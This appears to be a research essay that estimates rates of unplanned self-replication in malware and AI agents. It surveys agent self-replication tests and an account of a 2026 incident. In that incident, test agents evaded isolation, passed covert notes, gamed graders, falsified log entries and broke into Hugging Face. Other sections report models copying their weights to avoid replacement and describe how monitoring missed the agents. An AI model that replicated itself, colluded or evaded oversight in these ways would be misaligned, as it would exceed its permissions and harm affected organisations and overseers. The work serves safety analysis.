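Even if every event is visible, the record is also too short to distinguish "once in a thousand years" from "never". At a rate of once in a thousand years, there would still be a 96% chance of seeing no cases in 40 years, compared with 100% if it never happens, so the empty record favours "never" by only 1.04 to 1. Anyone who holds that unplanned replication in ordinary software is impossible therefore has to argue from how programs work.

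### Spontaneous origin

For spontaneous origin, the result depends on how far the replicator would have spread. For a replicator that spread across the internet, *d* might be 0.95, and the record then limits such events to at most about one every 13 years. This limit is reasonably firm, and it covers the event most people fear.

For a replicator that stayed within one organisation, *s* might be 1% and *d* 5%, as in the last row of the table. The record would then be compatible with about 150 such events a year, or 6,000 since 1986. Nobody has evidence that even one occurred, but the record provides almost no information about them.

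We can also divide this limit by the number of opportunities to get a limit on the working fraction, *w*. If we treat each of Dinaburg's 5.4 billion memory errors a year as an opportunity, a limit of 150 a year means *w* is below one in 36 million. With the second row's more favourable values of *s* and *d*, *w* is below one in 55 billion.

The first figure is close to the one in 29 million that Knierim and colleagues found for random programs in their much easier setting. It would be very surprising if flipped bits turned real programs into replicators nearly as often. Yet on the less favourable assumptions, the malware record could hardly rule that out. Even without the record, there is reason to think the true *w* is far lower, because spreading on a real computer takes a great deal of code that most programs don't have.

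The calculation errs in both directions. It applies Dinaburg's 2011 estimate of memory errors to all 40 years, although there were fewer devices, and so fewer errors, before then. This makes the limit on *w* look tighter than it is. The calculation also leaves out software faults, which would add chances and tighten the limit. They would add fewer chances than the number of users suggests, because a fault in a commercial program is the same on every machine that runs it. A million people using the same faulty office program give that fault little more than one chance to produce a replicator.

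### Cumulative evolution

An evolving virus would have been much easier to see, because it would have left samples on many machines. If *s* is 0.8 and *d* is 0.95, the limit is one such series in ten years, and the empty record favours a rate of once in a thousand years over once in ten by 20 to 1. This is fairly strong evidence that cumulative evolution was rare in the malware that actually existed.

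The empty record is weaker evidence about why no malware has evolved in the wild. Suppose one copying error in 10,000 helped a worm to spread, and 18% of those useful variants established themselves. Conficker, one of the largest botnets ever seen, had 53,000 errors in six years, which would have produced about five useful variants, one of which would have lasted. The next useful error would have had to occur in that variant's descendants, and this would have taken at least another six years even if they had replaced the whole population.

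The one in 10,000 figure is invented and probably too high. But the example shows that we would expect no evolution in a population that copies almost perfectly, even if a fairly large share of its copying errors were useful. The record therefore leaves open whether malware with a higher error rate, written in a language more tolerant of errors, would have evolved.

Macro viruses came closest to having both, but they were widespread for much less than 40 years. If their heyday lasted five years, the rule of three limits recorded cases of evolution among them to 0.6 a year. Adjusting for the same *s* and *d* as before raises the limit to about 0.8 a year, eight times the limit for all malware. The lack of recorded cases in machine-code malware over the last 20 years does not lower this limit.

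### When the assumptions fail

The rule of three assumes a constant rate, but the number of computers has grown enormously since 1986. The empty record limits only the total, so the expected number of recorded events over the whole period is below three. If the rate doubled every five years along with the opportunities, most of that total would fall in the most recent years. The limit on today's rate would then be 0.42 recorded events a year, more than five times the constant-rate limit of 0.075. If better software has made faults rarer, today's limit would be below 0.075.

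The quality of observation has also varied. The WildList had become a poor guide by 2007, and other sources have only partly replaced it. If only the 21 years from 1986 to 2007 counted as well observed, the limit would roughly double to 0.14 a year.

The limit also assumes that the events are independent, and the Twitter switch suggests that they are not. One broken component or faulty release can cause many errors at once. Suppose origin events came in groups of 100, and each event had a 1.8% chance of being recorded, independently of the others in its group. At least one event in a group would then be recorded 84% of the time. The limit would become 0.09 groups a year, or nine events a year instead of four.

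If analysts would instead see or miss each group as a whole, because they would all make the same mistake about it, only 1.8% of groups would leave any trace. The limit would be four groups a year, or more than 400 events. Clustering therefore always loosens the limit, but only slightly when each event is detected or missed by chance, and much more when analysts share the same mistake.

Uncertainty about *d* has a similar effect. Suppose that *s* is 0.8 and that, as in the earlier example of ten missed events, *d* is equally likely to be 0.05 throughout or 0.9 throughout. Using the average *d* in the formula gives a limit of one origin event in five years. The correct method is to average the chance of an empty record over the two cases, which gives a limit of 1.4 events a year, seven times as high. At that rate, a *d* of 0.9 would almost certainly have produced a record, so nearly all the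 remaining chance of an empty one comes from the case where *d* is 0.05 because analysts were looking for the wrong thing. Another 40 years of the same kind of observation would halve the limit to about 0.7 events a year. Establishing that *d* is 0.9 would lower it to about one event in ten years without any further observation.

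## Which of these estimates still hold for AI agents

The limit of 0.075 recorded events a year comes from viruses, worms and office software, and it applies to the number of opportunities multiplied by *w*, *s* and *d*. Unplanned replication among AI agents depends on the same four factors, but their values may be very different. To get a limit for agents, we would have to multiply 0.075 by all four ratios of agent value to malware value, one for each factor.

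Nobody has measured these ratios. We can still work out which are probably above or below 1, although the answer depends on what an agent copies.

### What an agent could copy

An agent might copy its weights to another machine and start them there. The copy would also need the agent's prompts and its harness, the program that runs the model in a loop and gives it tools. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study from Palisade Research, defines copying as the transfer of all three. A copy that has them can run without the original agent. But many of the most capable models run only on their developers' servers, and an agent that uses one of them cannot access its own weights.

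An agent could instead copy only its instructions and memory files, which are tiny compared with weights, and connect them to the same model over the internet. The copy would work only as long as the model's provider served it. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* mentions a criminal version, in which a worm steals people's credentials and uses them to pay a commercial AI provider.

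The third possibility is a passage of text that one agent writes and another reads, remembers and repeats. It can spread without anything new running on any machine. Air and colleagues mention a 2024 demonstration by Cohen and colleagues in which a prompt spread between AI-powered applications through the documents those applications retrieved. Cohen and colleagues designed that prompt to replicate, but an unplanned replicator would be a passage that agents happened to keep passing on.

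### Opportunities that need no error

In these estimates, only faulty copies were counted as opportunities for a virus, and only faults for an ordinary program. For an agent, any run in which it could copy itself and might judge that doing so would help with its task is an opportunity, even without a fault. Slammer had almost no chances to change in 200 billion copies because it copied itself accurately, but accurate copying does not stop an agent from deciding to copy itself.

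There seems to be no published count of runs in which an agent has access to its own files and to a second machine. Ten million such runs a day would give about 3.7 billion opportunities for copying a year, or two-thirds of Artem Dinaburg's estimate for memory errors worldwide. Opportunities to copy weights must be much rarer, because the agent has to be able to read the weights it runs on. Opportunities to copy text are probably the most common, since agents read and write text in nearly everything they do.

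The warning about correlated trials applies to agents too. Agents that run on the same model have the same behavioral tendencies, so a billion runs of one model in similar situations amount to far fewer than a billion independent trials. New models add fresh trials, and they arrive quickly. Air and colleagues tested three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus released within nine months of one another. A long period without unplanned replication in older versions is therefore weak evidence about the next one.

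### Repair and rewording

Malware and agents differ mainly in *w*. A virus can do nothing about damage to its own code, but an agent can see that a copy has failed to start, read the error message, change something and try again.

Retrying makes a large difference when a task has many steps. Air and colleagues divide replication into eight steps, from finding the target machine to getting an answer from the new copy. If each step works 70% of the time, a program with one attempt at each completes all eight only 6% of the time (0.7^8). Allowing one retry per step raises this to 47%, and allowing two raises it to 80%. These figures assume that the agent notices every failure and that a retry is as likely to work as the first attempt, which is optimistic if the agent keeps making the same mistake.

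Agents can already do some of this repair work. William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of Anthropic tested whether small models could install an AI model on hardware they had not seen before. Their paper, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), reports that a model with 9 billion parameters succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, describes the model, Qwen3.5-9B, reading error logs and writing its own installation scripts. Qwen3.5-9B installed a different model, Llama3.1-8B.

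Text also tolerates change because its reader works from the meaning. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) gives an example from a simulated network of agents. An agent assigned to fabricate published an article about Nano Guava, a nonexistent OpenAI model. An honest agent accepted the claim, noted in its private memory that the article confirmed the release, and wrote its own article. The wording was new, but the second article kept the product's name and supposed advantages. A machine-code virus could not survive so much rewriting. However, the example covers only one step, and the text would be a replicator only if readers of the second article also accepted the claim and wrote articles repeating it.

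An agent's instructions are text that a model reads, so a misspelt word in them seldom matters. The harness is code and breaks the way other code does, including the code of Hintze's small language models.

Nobody knows how much higher *w* might be for AI agents, and the possible range is enormous. With ordinary programs, the malware record limits *w* to less than one in 36 million or one in 55 billion, depending on the assumed *s* and *d*. Those limits apply to random damage, whereas a competent programmer who sets out to write a self-copying program usually succeeds. The chance that an agent succeeds when it sets out to copy itself lies somewhere between the two.

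A factor of a thousand is small within that range. If *w* were a thousand times higher and everything else stayed the same, the limit would rise from 0.075 recorded events a year to 75, or about one every five days. That limit would be too high to be useful, because people who worry about unplanned replication are worried about much rarer events.

Other factors could offset the increase. If agents had only a thousandth as many opportunities to copy their weights as ordinary software has faults, the limit would be 0.075 again. But relying on this would require evidence about how often agents can reach their weights, which the malware record doesn't provide.

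### What the replication tests measured

Air and colleagues distinguish propensity (whether an AI system tries to replicate) from capability (whether it succeeds if it tries). For an agent that copies itself unasked, *w* is the product of the two. Most tests measure capability, because researchers tell the agent to replicate.

Two earlier tests, which Air and colleagues summarise, left out the break-in or tested it separately. Pan and colleagues gave an agent direct access to the target machine. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B, a model whose weights anyone can download, and replicated in 70% of attempts. RepliBench, a set of tests by Black and colleagues, split replication into separate skills such as obtaining computers and copying weights. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but the researchers never tested all the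 skills in one run.

Air and colleagues combined the steps. They told an agent to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working AI model and its harness on it. A run succeeded if the installed model answered requests. Their main success rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task, but the last column of the table includes them.

| Model | Success when it did not refuse | Success over all runs |
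|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% (2 of 36) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% (6 of 37) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% (29 of 36) | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% (12 of 36) | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% (16 of 48) | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% (9 of 47) | 7% |

Opus's success rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which came out in August and November 2025, never succeeded. The samples are small, and each server had one easy weakness and no other defences, so the percentages are better evidence of the trend than of success rates on real networks.

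The Claude and GPT models could not copy their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. The 81% is the rate at which Opus 4.6 set up this weaker model. A replicator's copies must also be able to replicate, and Qwen's success rate was 19%. Copies of Qwen that attacked a second server succeeded in 9% of runs, and the rate at the third server was 6%.

Air and colleagues also ran one chain without any help between steps. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada, and it copied itself to the United States, from there to Finland and from there to India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy received the original prompt. They stopped the chain there, so nobody knows how long it would have continued.

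The largest drop in success came after the break-in. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the first server in 64% of runs, but found the model files it was supposed to copy in only 26%. An agent that replicated by accident inside its own organisation might already have access to other machines. If so, its success would depend mostly on finding and copying the files, which the models did badly.

Researchers in Toronto built a worm with a similar purpose in 2026. In an isolated network, it found weaknesses in about 80% of cases, exploited about 53% of those, and copied itself in 88% of the cases where it got in, with some ready-made tools for the copying. Multiplying the three rates gives about 37% for the whole sequence. Volný's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech news report, describes a worm from June 2026 that works out its approach for each environment as it runs. According to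 the report, the researchers withheld some operating details to prevent misuse.

Zhou and Freeman's largest test used a stronger open-weight model, GLM-5.2, which had to spread a separate 8-billion-parameter model to eight devices. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reports that it reached all eight in four of five attempts, and 华尔街见闻 reports that it reached seven in the fifth. The test was much easier than a real attack because, according to Volný, the devices were emulations that let anybody in. The Russian report *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026) explains that the researchers deliberately left out the break-in because earlier work had covered it and they wanted to know whether a model could set up an AI system on an unfamiliar device.

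As with Opus 4.6, the model that did the spreading copied a different model. Zhou and Freeman write that models of up to 30 billion parameters can do many of the steps but make mistakes when they have to do them all in sequence. They expect small models to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its current pace. No one has publicly shown a replicator of this kind spreading between real consumer devices.

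Hintze instead tested whether existing models could write a small replicating language model from a description of the environment it would run in. Five of nine flagship models managed it, as did two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. None of the eighteen smaller or compressed models he ran locally did. The request to Claude Opus 5.5 triggered its provider's content filter, but the same model had written Hintze's own replicators as his coding assistant, so refusal depended on how the request reached the model.

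### From ability to unasked attempts

Given these results, the capability part of *w* is much larger than it was in 2025. The results are weak evidence of how often replication would start unplanned, because people designed the tests and nearly always told the agents to replicate.

Two experiments come closer. Air and colleagues report that over half of the models tried to replicate when Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave them access to a cluster of machines and put them under operational pressure. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that frontier models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server when they learned that they would be replaced. Both teams designed situations that made copying attractive. How often agents meet such situations in ordinary work is unknown, and their behavior outside planned tests is better evidence on that point.

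Even rare situations could be enough for an agent to exceed both malware limits. Suppose an agent met such a situation once in every million runs, tried to copy itself in half of those situations, and succeeded in a third of its attempts. Then *w* would be about one in six million, which is six times the looser malware limit and about 9,000 times the tighter one. All three inputs are invented for illustration.

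Propensity could also be zero, because a developer may train a model so thoroughly against copying itself that it never tries, however capable it becomes. GPT-5.4 gives some support for this, since it refused in 46 of its 82 runs. But those runs explicitly asked it to break into a server and install a model there. An agent that moves to a new machine because its old one is running out of space may not recognise that it is doing anything similar.

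### Whether a replicating agent would spread

The mathematics of early extinction applies to both viruses and AI agents, but the values of *R* that antivirus researchers measured do not apply to agents, because they depended on diskettes, Windows and scanners.

Model weights take much longer to copy than the Slammer worm, which was 376 bytes long. At one byte per parameter, a model with 122 billion parameters is 122 gigabytes and takes about 2.7 hours to send over a 100-megabit connection. A model with 9 billion parameters would take 12 minutes. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, an expert named Watkins says that replication is infeasible at present for something as powerful as Claude Mythos because of the resources required.

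On weak hardware, setting up the AI system takes longer than moving the file. Volný reports that setup took 28 to 51 hours for the smaller model in Anthropic's study and 71 to 150 hours for the larger. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator of this kind to need days to double its numbers.

The Mirai botnet gives a rough idea of what that means for *R*. *Anthropic предупреждает* reports that isolating infected networks cleared 92% of Mirai in 14 days. At a constant removal rate, an infected device would last 5.5 days on average. If each copy worked on one device at a time and every attempt succeeded, a copy of the smaller model could make 2.6 to 4.7 further copies in that time, and a copy of the larger 0.9 to 1.9. If only one attempt in three succeeded, the smaller model would make 0.9 to 1.6 copies and the larger would be well below the threshold of 1. Quarantine can begin only after somebody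 notices the spread, so these figures describe the later stage of an outbreak.

To keep *R* at 1, a copy that succeeds in 6% of its attempts, as Qwen did at the third server, needs to make an average of 17 attempts before it is removed. An average of 20 attempts would raise *R* to 1.2, and *s* would be about 17% if the chance of removal were the same after each attempt.

Other differences make replication easier for an agent. Patching stops a worm that depends on one weakness, but an agent that fails on one kind of device can try something else. Zhou and Freeman emphasise that a model could work out unfamiliar devices by itself, which ordinary malware can't do. An agent may also not have to carry its weights. In a minority of successful runs, Air and colleagues' agents downloaded the model from Hugging Face, a public model library, without anyone suggesting it.

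A single new line of self-copying agents may die out by chance, but shared models could also remove that protection. If a new model version tends to copy itself in some common situation, thousands of agents could do so in the same week, with the same effect as a self-copying fault in widely installed software.

For agents that copy only their instructions and memory files, the strongest defence is the model's provider, which can close the accounts that the copies use. If all the copies use one account, closing it stops them all. No one had comparable control over a DOS virus. How much this lowers *s* depends on whether the provider looks for such copies and whether a copy can move to another model, perhaps an open-weight one on a rented machine.

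Nobody has measured *R* for text, and it would depend on how many agents read one another's output. If a closed group of agents shared a notice board, a passage might spread quickly through the whole group as they repeated it to one another, but it could not spread any further. Some macro viruses likewise never left the company where they arose.

### Whether anyone would notice

Transferring a large model is easier to detect than transferring a tiny worm. According to TechRadar, the Anthropic researchers think an AI worm can spread quickly or stealthily, but not both, because transfers of several gigabytes and traffic between machines that don't normally communicate would show up on the network. Hintze likewise thinks the covert spread of a current large model would be easy to detect, though better hardware and algorithms may change this.

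Scanning the weights file would not help detect a replicated agent. An exact copy of a popular open-weight model has the same hash as the copies people download deliberately, so antivirus companies would have reason to treat it as harmless. An agent that fetched the weights from Hugging Face would look like any other user. Analysts would have to notice the agent's behaviour, mainly from the network traffic that follows the copying.

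Unplanned copying may be easier to recognise in agents than it was in viruses. A virus contains no record of who wrote it or why. An agent usually leaves a log of its instructions and actions, which an investigator can search for a request to replicate. In Air and colleagues' chain, each copy carried the original prompt, which proved that a person had started it. The second half of *d* should therefore be higher for agents, as long as somebody keeps and reads the logs.

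Copies could be harder to find if they do no harm. In the comments on *personality self replicators*, a LessWrong post, one participant suggests that most self-replicating agents might earn money honestly and be welcome as trading partners. Antivirus companies heard mostly about viruses that caused trouble, and nobody would complain about an agent like this. A second copy of a useful assistant on a company's server also looks like something a colleague installed.

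Text is the hardest of the three to track because it has no fixed form to search for, and security companies don't collect reports of phrases that agents repeat. People who kept seeing the same odd claim would probably blame a common mistake in the training data.

### Whether copies would inherit enough to evolve

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that copying and competition are not enough for evolution. His essay *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* starts from Price's equation, which in its simplest form is

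change in the average characteristic = covariance(relative fitness, characteristic),

where relative fitness is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population's average. Suppose half the agents in a population have useful notes, and these agents make twice as many copies as the rest. Their relative fitness is 4/3 and that of the others 2/3, so the covariance is 1/6, and the share with useful notes rises from one half to two-thirds in a generation.

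That holds only if every copy inherits the notes. If half the copies lose them, the share falls to one third. A characteristic that is still rare spreads only if (1 + *a*)(1 − *u*) > 1, where *a* is its advantage and *u* is the share of copies that lose it. A 3% advantage disappears if more than 2.9% of copies lose the characteristic, while one that doubles the number of copies can still spread if fewer than half the copies lose it.

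Yudkowsky uses corporations as his example. They compete and sometimes found new firms, but a firm's character depends heavily on its leaders, who cannot be in two firms at once. If a firm's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, the effects of selection more than four generations ago are lost. DNA copying introduces only about one error per hundred million letters in each generation, so a gene with a 3% advantage can spread over 768 generations and still be there when the next useful gene appears.

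Agents that copy their weights have the opposite problem, because exact copies leave no variation to select. Hintze also tested small models that copied their weights with mutations. These lines broke down, stopped changing, or improved a little and then stalled. He found that selection lowers the mutation rate, and that a language model can lower its own rate to zero, as Sperl's programs did when a mutation switched off further mutation. In Hintze's other method, a parent trains its child on text the parent writes. This passed on only part of the parent's knowledge and took days of computing for a very small model. He considers it infeasible for large models at present.

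An agent's notes lie between these extremes, and they can change while the weights stay the same. *adaptive agentic worms are here*, another LessWrong post, compares this to human culture, which changed enormously while the brain stayed much the same. Anthropic's study offers some evidence for this. According to 24 Chasa, when each generation of Qwen3.5-9B received its predecessors' records, its success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%. If a line's number of copies were proportional to that success rate, a line with an 84% rate would keep its advantage even if up to 46% of copies lost the notes. For a line with a 61% rate, the limit would be 26%.

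Loose heredity is therefore less of an obstacle when each improvement is large. But the rise came over a few generations in a laboratory, and it may level off once the notes contain the obvious fixes. The rise also came from learning, since the model wrote down what had worked and its successors read it. Neither this test nor the other replication tests showed cumulative evolution among agents. Selection by people who keep the agents they like would be a different process.

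### Accidental variants of designed AI worms

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objects that a single change can be enough to do harm. He describes tiny machines that copy themselves until a built-in circuit stops them. If one machine's offspring lack the circuit, they can multiply without limit, and no complex adaptation has to evolve first.

Past worms had limits of this kind. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for the research centre GovAI, recall that WannaCry stopped after seven hours in 2017 because its code included an accidental kill switch. NotPetya's makers tried to confine the damage to Ukraine, and failed. An AI worm might carry such a limit as a sentence in its instructions. If each copy rewrote its instructions and had a 1% chance of dropping that sentence, about 37% of lineages would still have it after 100 generations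 (0.99^100), and the lineages without it would probably have spread further. A careful designer can prevent this by having each copy pass on the exact text, as Air and colleagues' agents did.

The number of such accidents would depend on how many worms people release. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Halstead and Righetti, with the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed cybersecurity experts and experienced forecasters in rounds of 17 to 21 people. They asked about a future in which freely available AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop the most powerful kind of attack code within three months. Such code spreads through widely used software without any action by its users.

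In that case, the median estimated chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected total damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The median expert thought AI would reach that level in 2031, and the median forecaster thought 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, because the answers came before Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which was much better at developing attacks.

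These estimates cover damage from worms that people write on purpose, not from accidental variants, and they come from a small group who disagreed widely about several of the inputs. But if AI made worms easier to write, accidental variants could arise from a larger number of worms that were already able to spread. The malware record is a better guide to this route than to spontaneous origin, and it includes dozens of accidental variants.

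### The factors compared

The table gives the likely direction of each factor relative to its malware value, for an agent that starts to replicate unasked.

| Factor | Weights | Instructions and memory files | Text that agents pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities | Unknown, probably lower: few agents can read their own weights | Unknown, could be similar or higher | Probably higher: nearly every exchange between agents |
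| Discount for correlated trials | Carries over: many runs, few models | Carries over | Carries over |
| *w* | Capability much higher in tests, propensity unknown | Probably higher: small files, and the agent can repair a failed copy | Probably higher: rewording does little damage, but most text is never repeated |
| *s* | Unknown: adapts to new devices, but slow to copy | Unknown: quick to copy, but the provider can cut it off | Unknown: nobody has measured *R* |
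| *d* | Probably higher: heavy traffic, and logs that show whether anyone asked | Unknown: logs help, but a copy looks like a normal installation | Probably lower: no fixed form, and nobody collects reports |
| Heredity | Exact, so no evolution | Loose, but large improvements can persist | Loosest, and probably too loose for small advantages to add up |

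## What populations of AI agents have done so far

Most entries in that comparison come from tests or guesses, because AI agents have worked in large numbers for only a couple of years. We can still check their short record for the same things as the malware record: whether anything made copies, whether a person planned the copies, whether they led to further copies, and whether some variants spread better than others. With agents, we also have to identify what was copied, because a habit or a piece of text can spread among agents that are already running without any agent starting a new one.

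### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model library Hugging Face. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack, and OpenAI ran it without some of the safeguards on its public products. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' logs. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation found a way to leave messages for one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

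Many of these agents had tasks with no solution. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents had worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks, but they wrongly believed that a grader would also check their method. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked.

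According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent that needed a missing file during a training run on 12 May left a note asking for it in a software store that many agents could reach. The next day, other agents came across such notes and began to leave their own. These were separate agents in OpenAI's own training runs, and OpenAI's experiments also launched the tens of thousands of agents involved in July. Some press coverage makes the episode sound like replication. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes how, in May, the model "spun out multiple iterations of itself". This would have been unplanned replication if an agent had started those copies unasked and the copies could do the same.

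Fortune's wording may reflect a feature of OpenAI's models, which can split a task among a few sub-agents when they have a tool for starting them. OpenAI built that feature on purpose, so copies made with it are planned.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists 16 dated events, and in none of them does an agent copy its weights or start another agent. This is some evidence about agents' propensity to replicate. By 19 July, after days of looking for anything that might help, agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. They had also collected passwords, internet access and clues about the grader, and had recruited agents that were already running. But the evidence is weak, because nearly all the agents in the attack ran on one model, and it is unclear whether any of them could have reached its weights.

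### What spread among the agents

The agents did pass on text and habits. As the board filled up, its main list of messages became unwieldy, and on 9 July an agent created a separate mailbox for replies and announced it. No other agent used it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first attempt, created its own mailbox and asked others to reply there, and they did. Some hours later, a third agent looked at another agent's mailbox, decided to adopt the convention, and set up its own, which eventually held 124 entries.

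An agent had copied the idea from another agent, no person had planned it, and one version had attracted users while an earlier one attracted none. Wijk and colleagues write that the convention went on to spread. But it is hard to tell copying from reinvention when nearly all the agents run on the same model, because such agents can resemble one another without having inherited anything. The agent that founded the main board did not know that others had started a different one about five hours earlier. It also assumed that the agents who joined its board had each discovered messaging independently, when many of them had found its messages.

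For the same reason, we cannot estimate an *R* for text from the incident. Agents mostly found the board while exploring the same software store, and OpenAI launched further batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, so the number of participants grew partly because there were more agents to find it. Most agents never took part. If the experiments launched only 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were 6% of them. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it, although OpenAI also quotes agents that recognised the attack as wrong and refused.

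Agents also improved their conventions deliberately. After one accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign important messages cryptographically so that readers could check who had written them. At least 19 agents had published keys for this by the end of 13 July, and a later group of agents that rediscovered the board took up the practice. Because the change was deliberate, it does not count as cumulative evolution in the sense used here, though no person designed it. The malware record has nothing quite like this. Conficker's improvements, for example, were made by its programmers.

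The agents' notes remained after the agents that wrote them had stopped running. On the morning of 9 July, the board's founder learned that a newcomer had the same task and a much larger budget, and posted its notes for the newcomer to use. While active, the newcomer sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. OpenAI had launched both agents, so the founder passed on only its notes. Ten days later, agents running on a different model found files that earlier agents had left in the software store and used them to regain administrator access. They did not need to contact the agents that had written the files.

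The agents left no successors. Each had a limited budget, and early on 12 July a large share stopped at the same moment, probably because some outside process ended their runs. Activity on the board then fell sharply. However well its habits spread, a population whose members cannot start new agents lasts only as long as somebody keeps launching more.

### A habit that training passed on

OpenAI wiped the first board on 6 July, when it replaced the software store after an outage. By 8 July agents had built new ones. OpenAI notes that these agents had trained while the first board existed, so the model itself, rather than any message, is part of the reason they built new boards.

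In reinforcement learning, a developer lets a model attempt tasks and makes whatever it did in the successful attempts more likely. OpenAI reviewed its training runs and found rare cases of agents without a communication tool improvising ways to communicate, and it concluded that training had reinforced this. In one run that contributed to the main model in the incident, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly level, while serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

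This process has variation, selection and inheritance. Behaviour that earned more reward became more common, and every later copy of the model inherited it. People planned the training and launched the copies, so no unplanned replication occurred, but nobody planned this behaviour. A tendency to self-copy could become common in the same way if copying ever helped agents complete their training tasks. It would not have to spread from one agent to the next, so it would avoid the chance early losses that end most new lines of replicators.

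Developers can also use training to remove a habit. OpenAI says it is now rewarding models for stopping when a task is broken, and training them to distrust unauthorised instructions. It also found that a model's rate of attacking surrounding systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. This is OpenAI's own measurement on one kind of task, but it suggests that the same model's propensity to attack can differ greatly between a test environment and ordinary use.

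### Chatbot personas and their seeds

In 2025, text written by chatbots spread much more widely, but people were the ones spreading it. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes a wave that began around April, in which users found themselves talking to similar "Spiral Personas". These claimed to be sentient, and users often came to treat them as partners or friends. Lopez could trace almost all the personas to some form of ChatGPT, probably GPT-4o.

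In about 30% of cases, according to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, the persona then drew its user into a project, such as spreading "seeds", short prompts designed to bring out more such personas. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* reports that users fairly often moved a persona to a different model, often seemingly at the AI's suggestion.

The seeds are harder to classify than a document that a person duplicates, because the chatbot proposed the copying and nobody seems to have designed it to do so. One user quoted by CivAI joked, "We are being used as copy and paste bots". Still, every copy depended on a person's decision. A commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* thought that people who believed the personas were sentient might see themselves as giving humanitarian aid, and considered this misguided altruism more than parasitism. On that view, the seeds spread like a petition and would stop spreading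 when people lost interest.

It is also unclear how many personas came from seeds. One model was talking to a very large number of people, and similar users could have brought out similar personas without seeing a seed. The personas that people moved to other models are better evidence of copying, since a different model would be less likely to produce the same character unprompted. To show that the seeds were replicators, somebody would have to measure how often a seed produces a persona and how often that persona's user then passes on another seed. Multiplying these two rates by the number of people who try each seed would give the seed's *R*. *Persona Parasitology*, a later post, notes that discussion of parasites had so far been mostly descriptive, and asks what the idea would predict.

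### Who noticed, and how long it took

These cases also give the first evidence about *d* for agents. The table follows the OpenAI agents from their first note on 12 May 2026.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | Days since the first note |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet | 14 |
| 27 June | A security alert led OpenAI staff to the board; they advised that the test need not stop | 46 |
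| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI found that somebody had taken over the software store | 54 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by AI agents of unknown origin | 65 |
| 19 July | Another alert at OpenAI, about unusual use of credentials | 68 |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack | 69 |

People at OpenAI therefore looked at some part of the agents' activity on four occasions, and the company understood its extent only after the last. Staff had traced the June alert to the board, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not understand what the board meant. That failure, rather than concealment by the agents, caused the delay. Similarly, antivirus archives held samples of Flame before anyone recognized why they mattered.

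One of the four alerts led to recognition. If each alert independently has a one in four chance of doing so, an unplanned replicator that set off a single alert and then died out would have a *d* of 25%, and one that set off four would have a *d* of about 68% (1 − 0.75^4). These figures are rough, because four alerts at one company are too few for a reliable estimate and the later alerts were more serious than the earlier ones. OpenAI has also changed its monitoring. It says its current system, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, *d* there is now higher than it was in May.

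Logs helped a great deal in recognising that nobody had planned an event. Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' instructions, which told them to use only the intended weakness. They traced nearly all of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents whose logs they had. The work took roughly $400,000 of computing credits, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. About 7% of the logs also contained entries that the agents under study had falsified while testing ways to mislead the grader, though those the researchers found were small and easy to spot.

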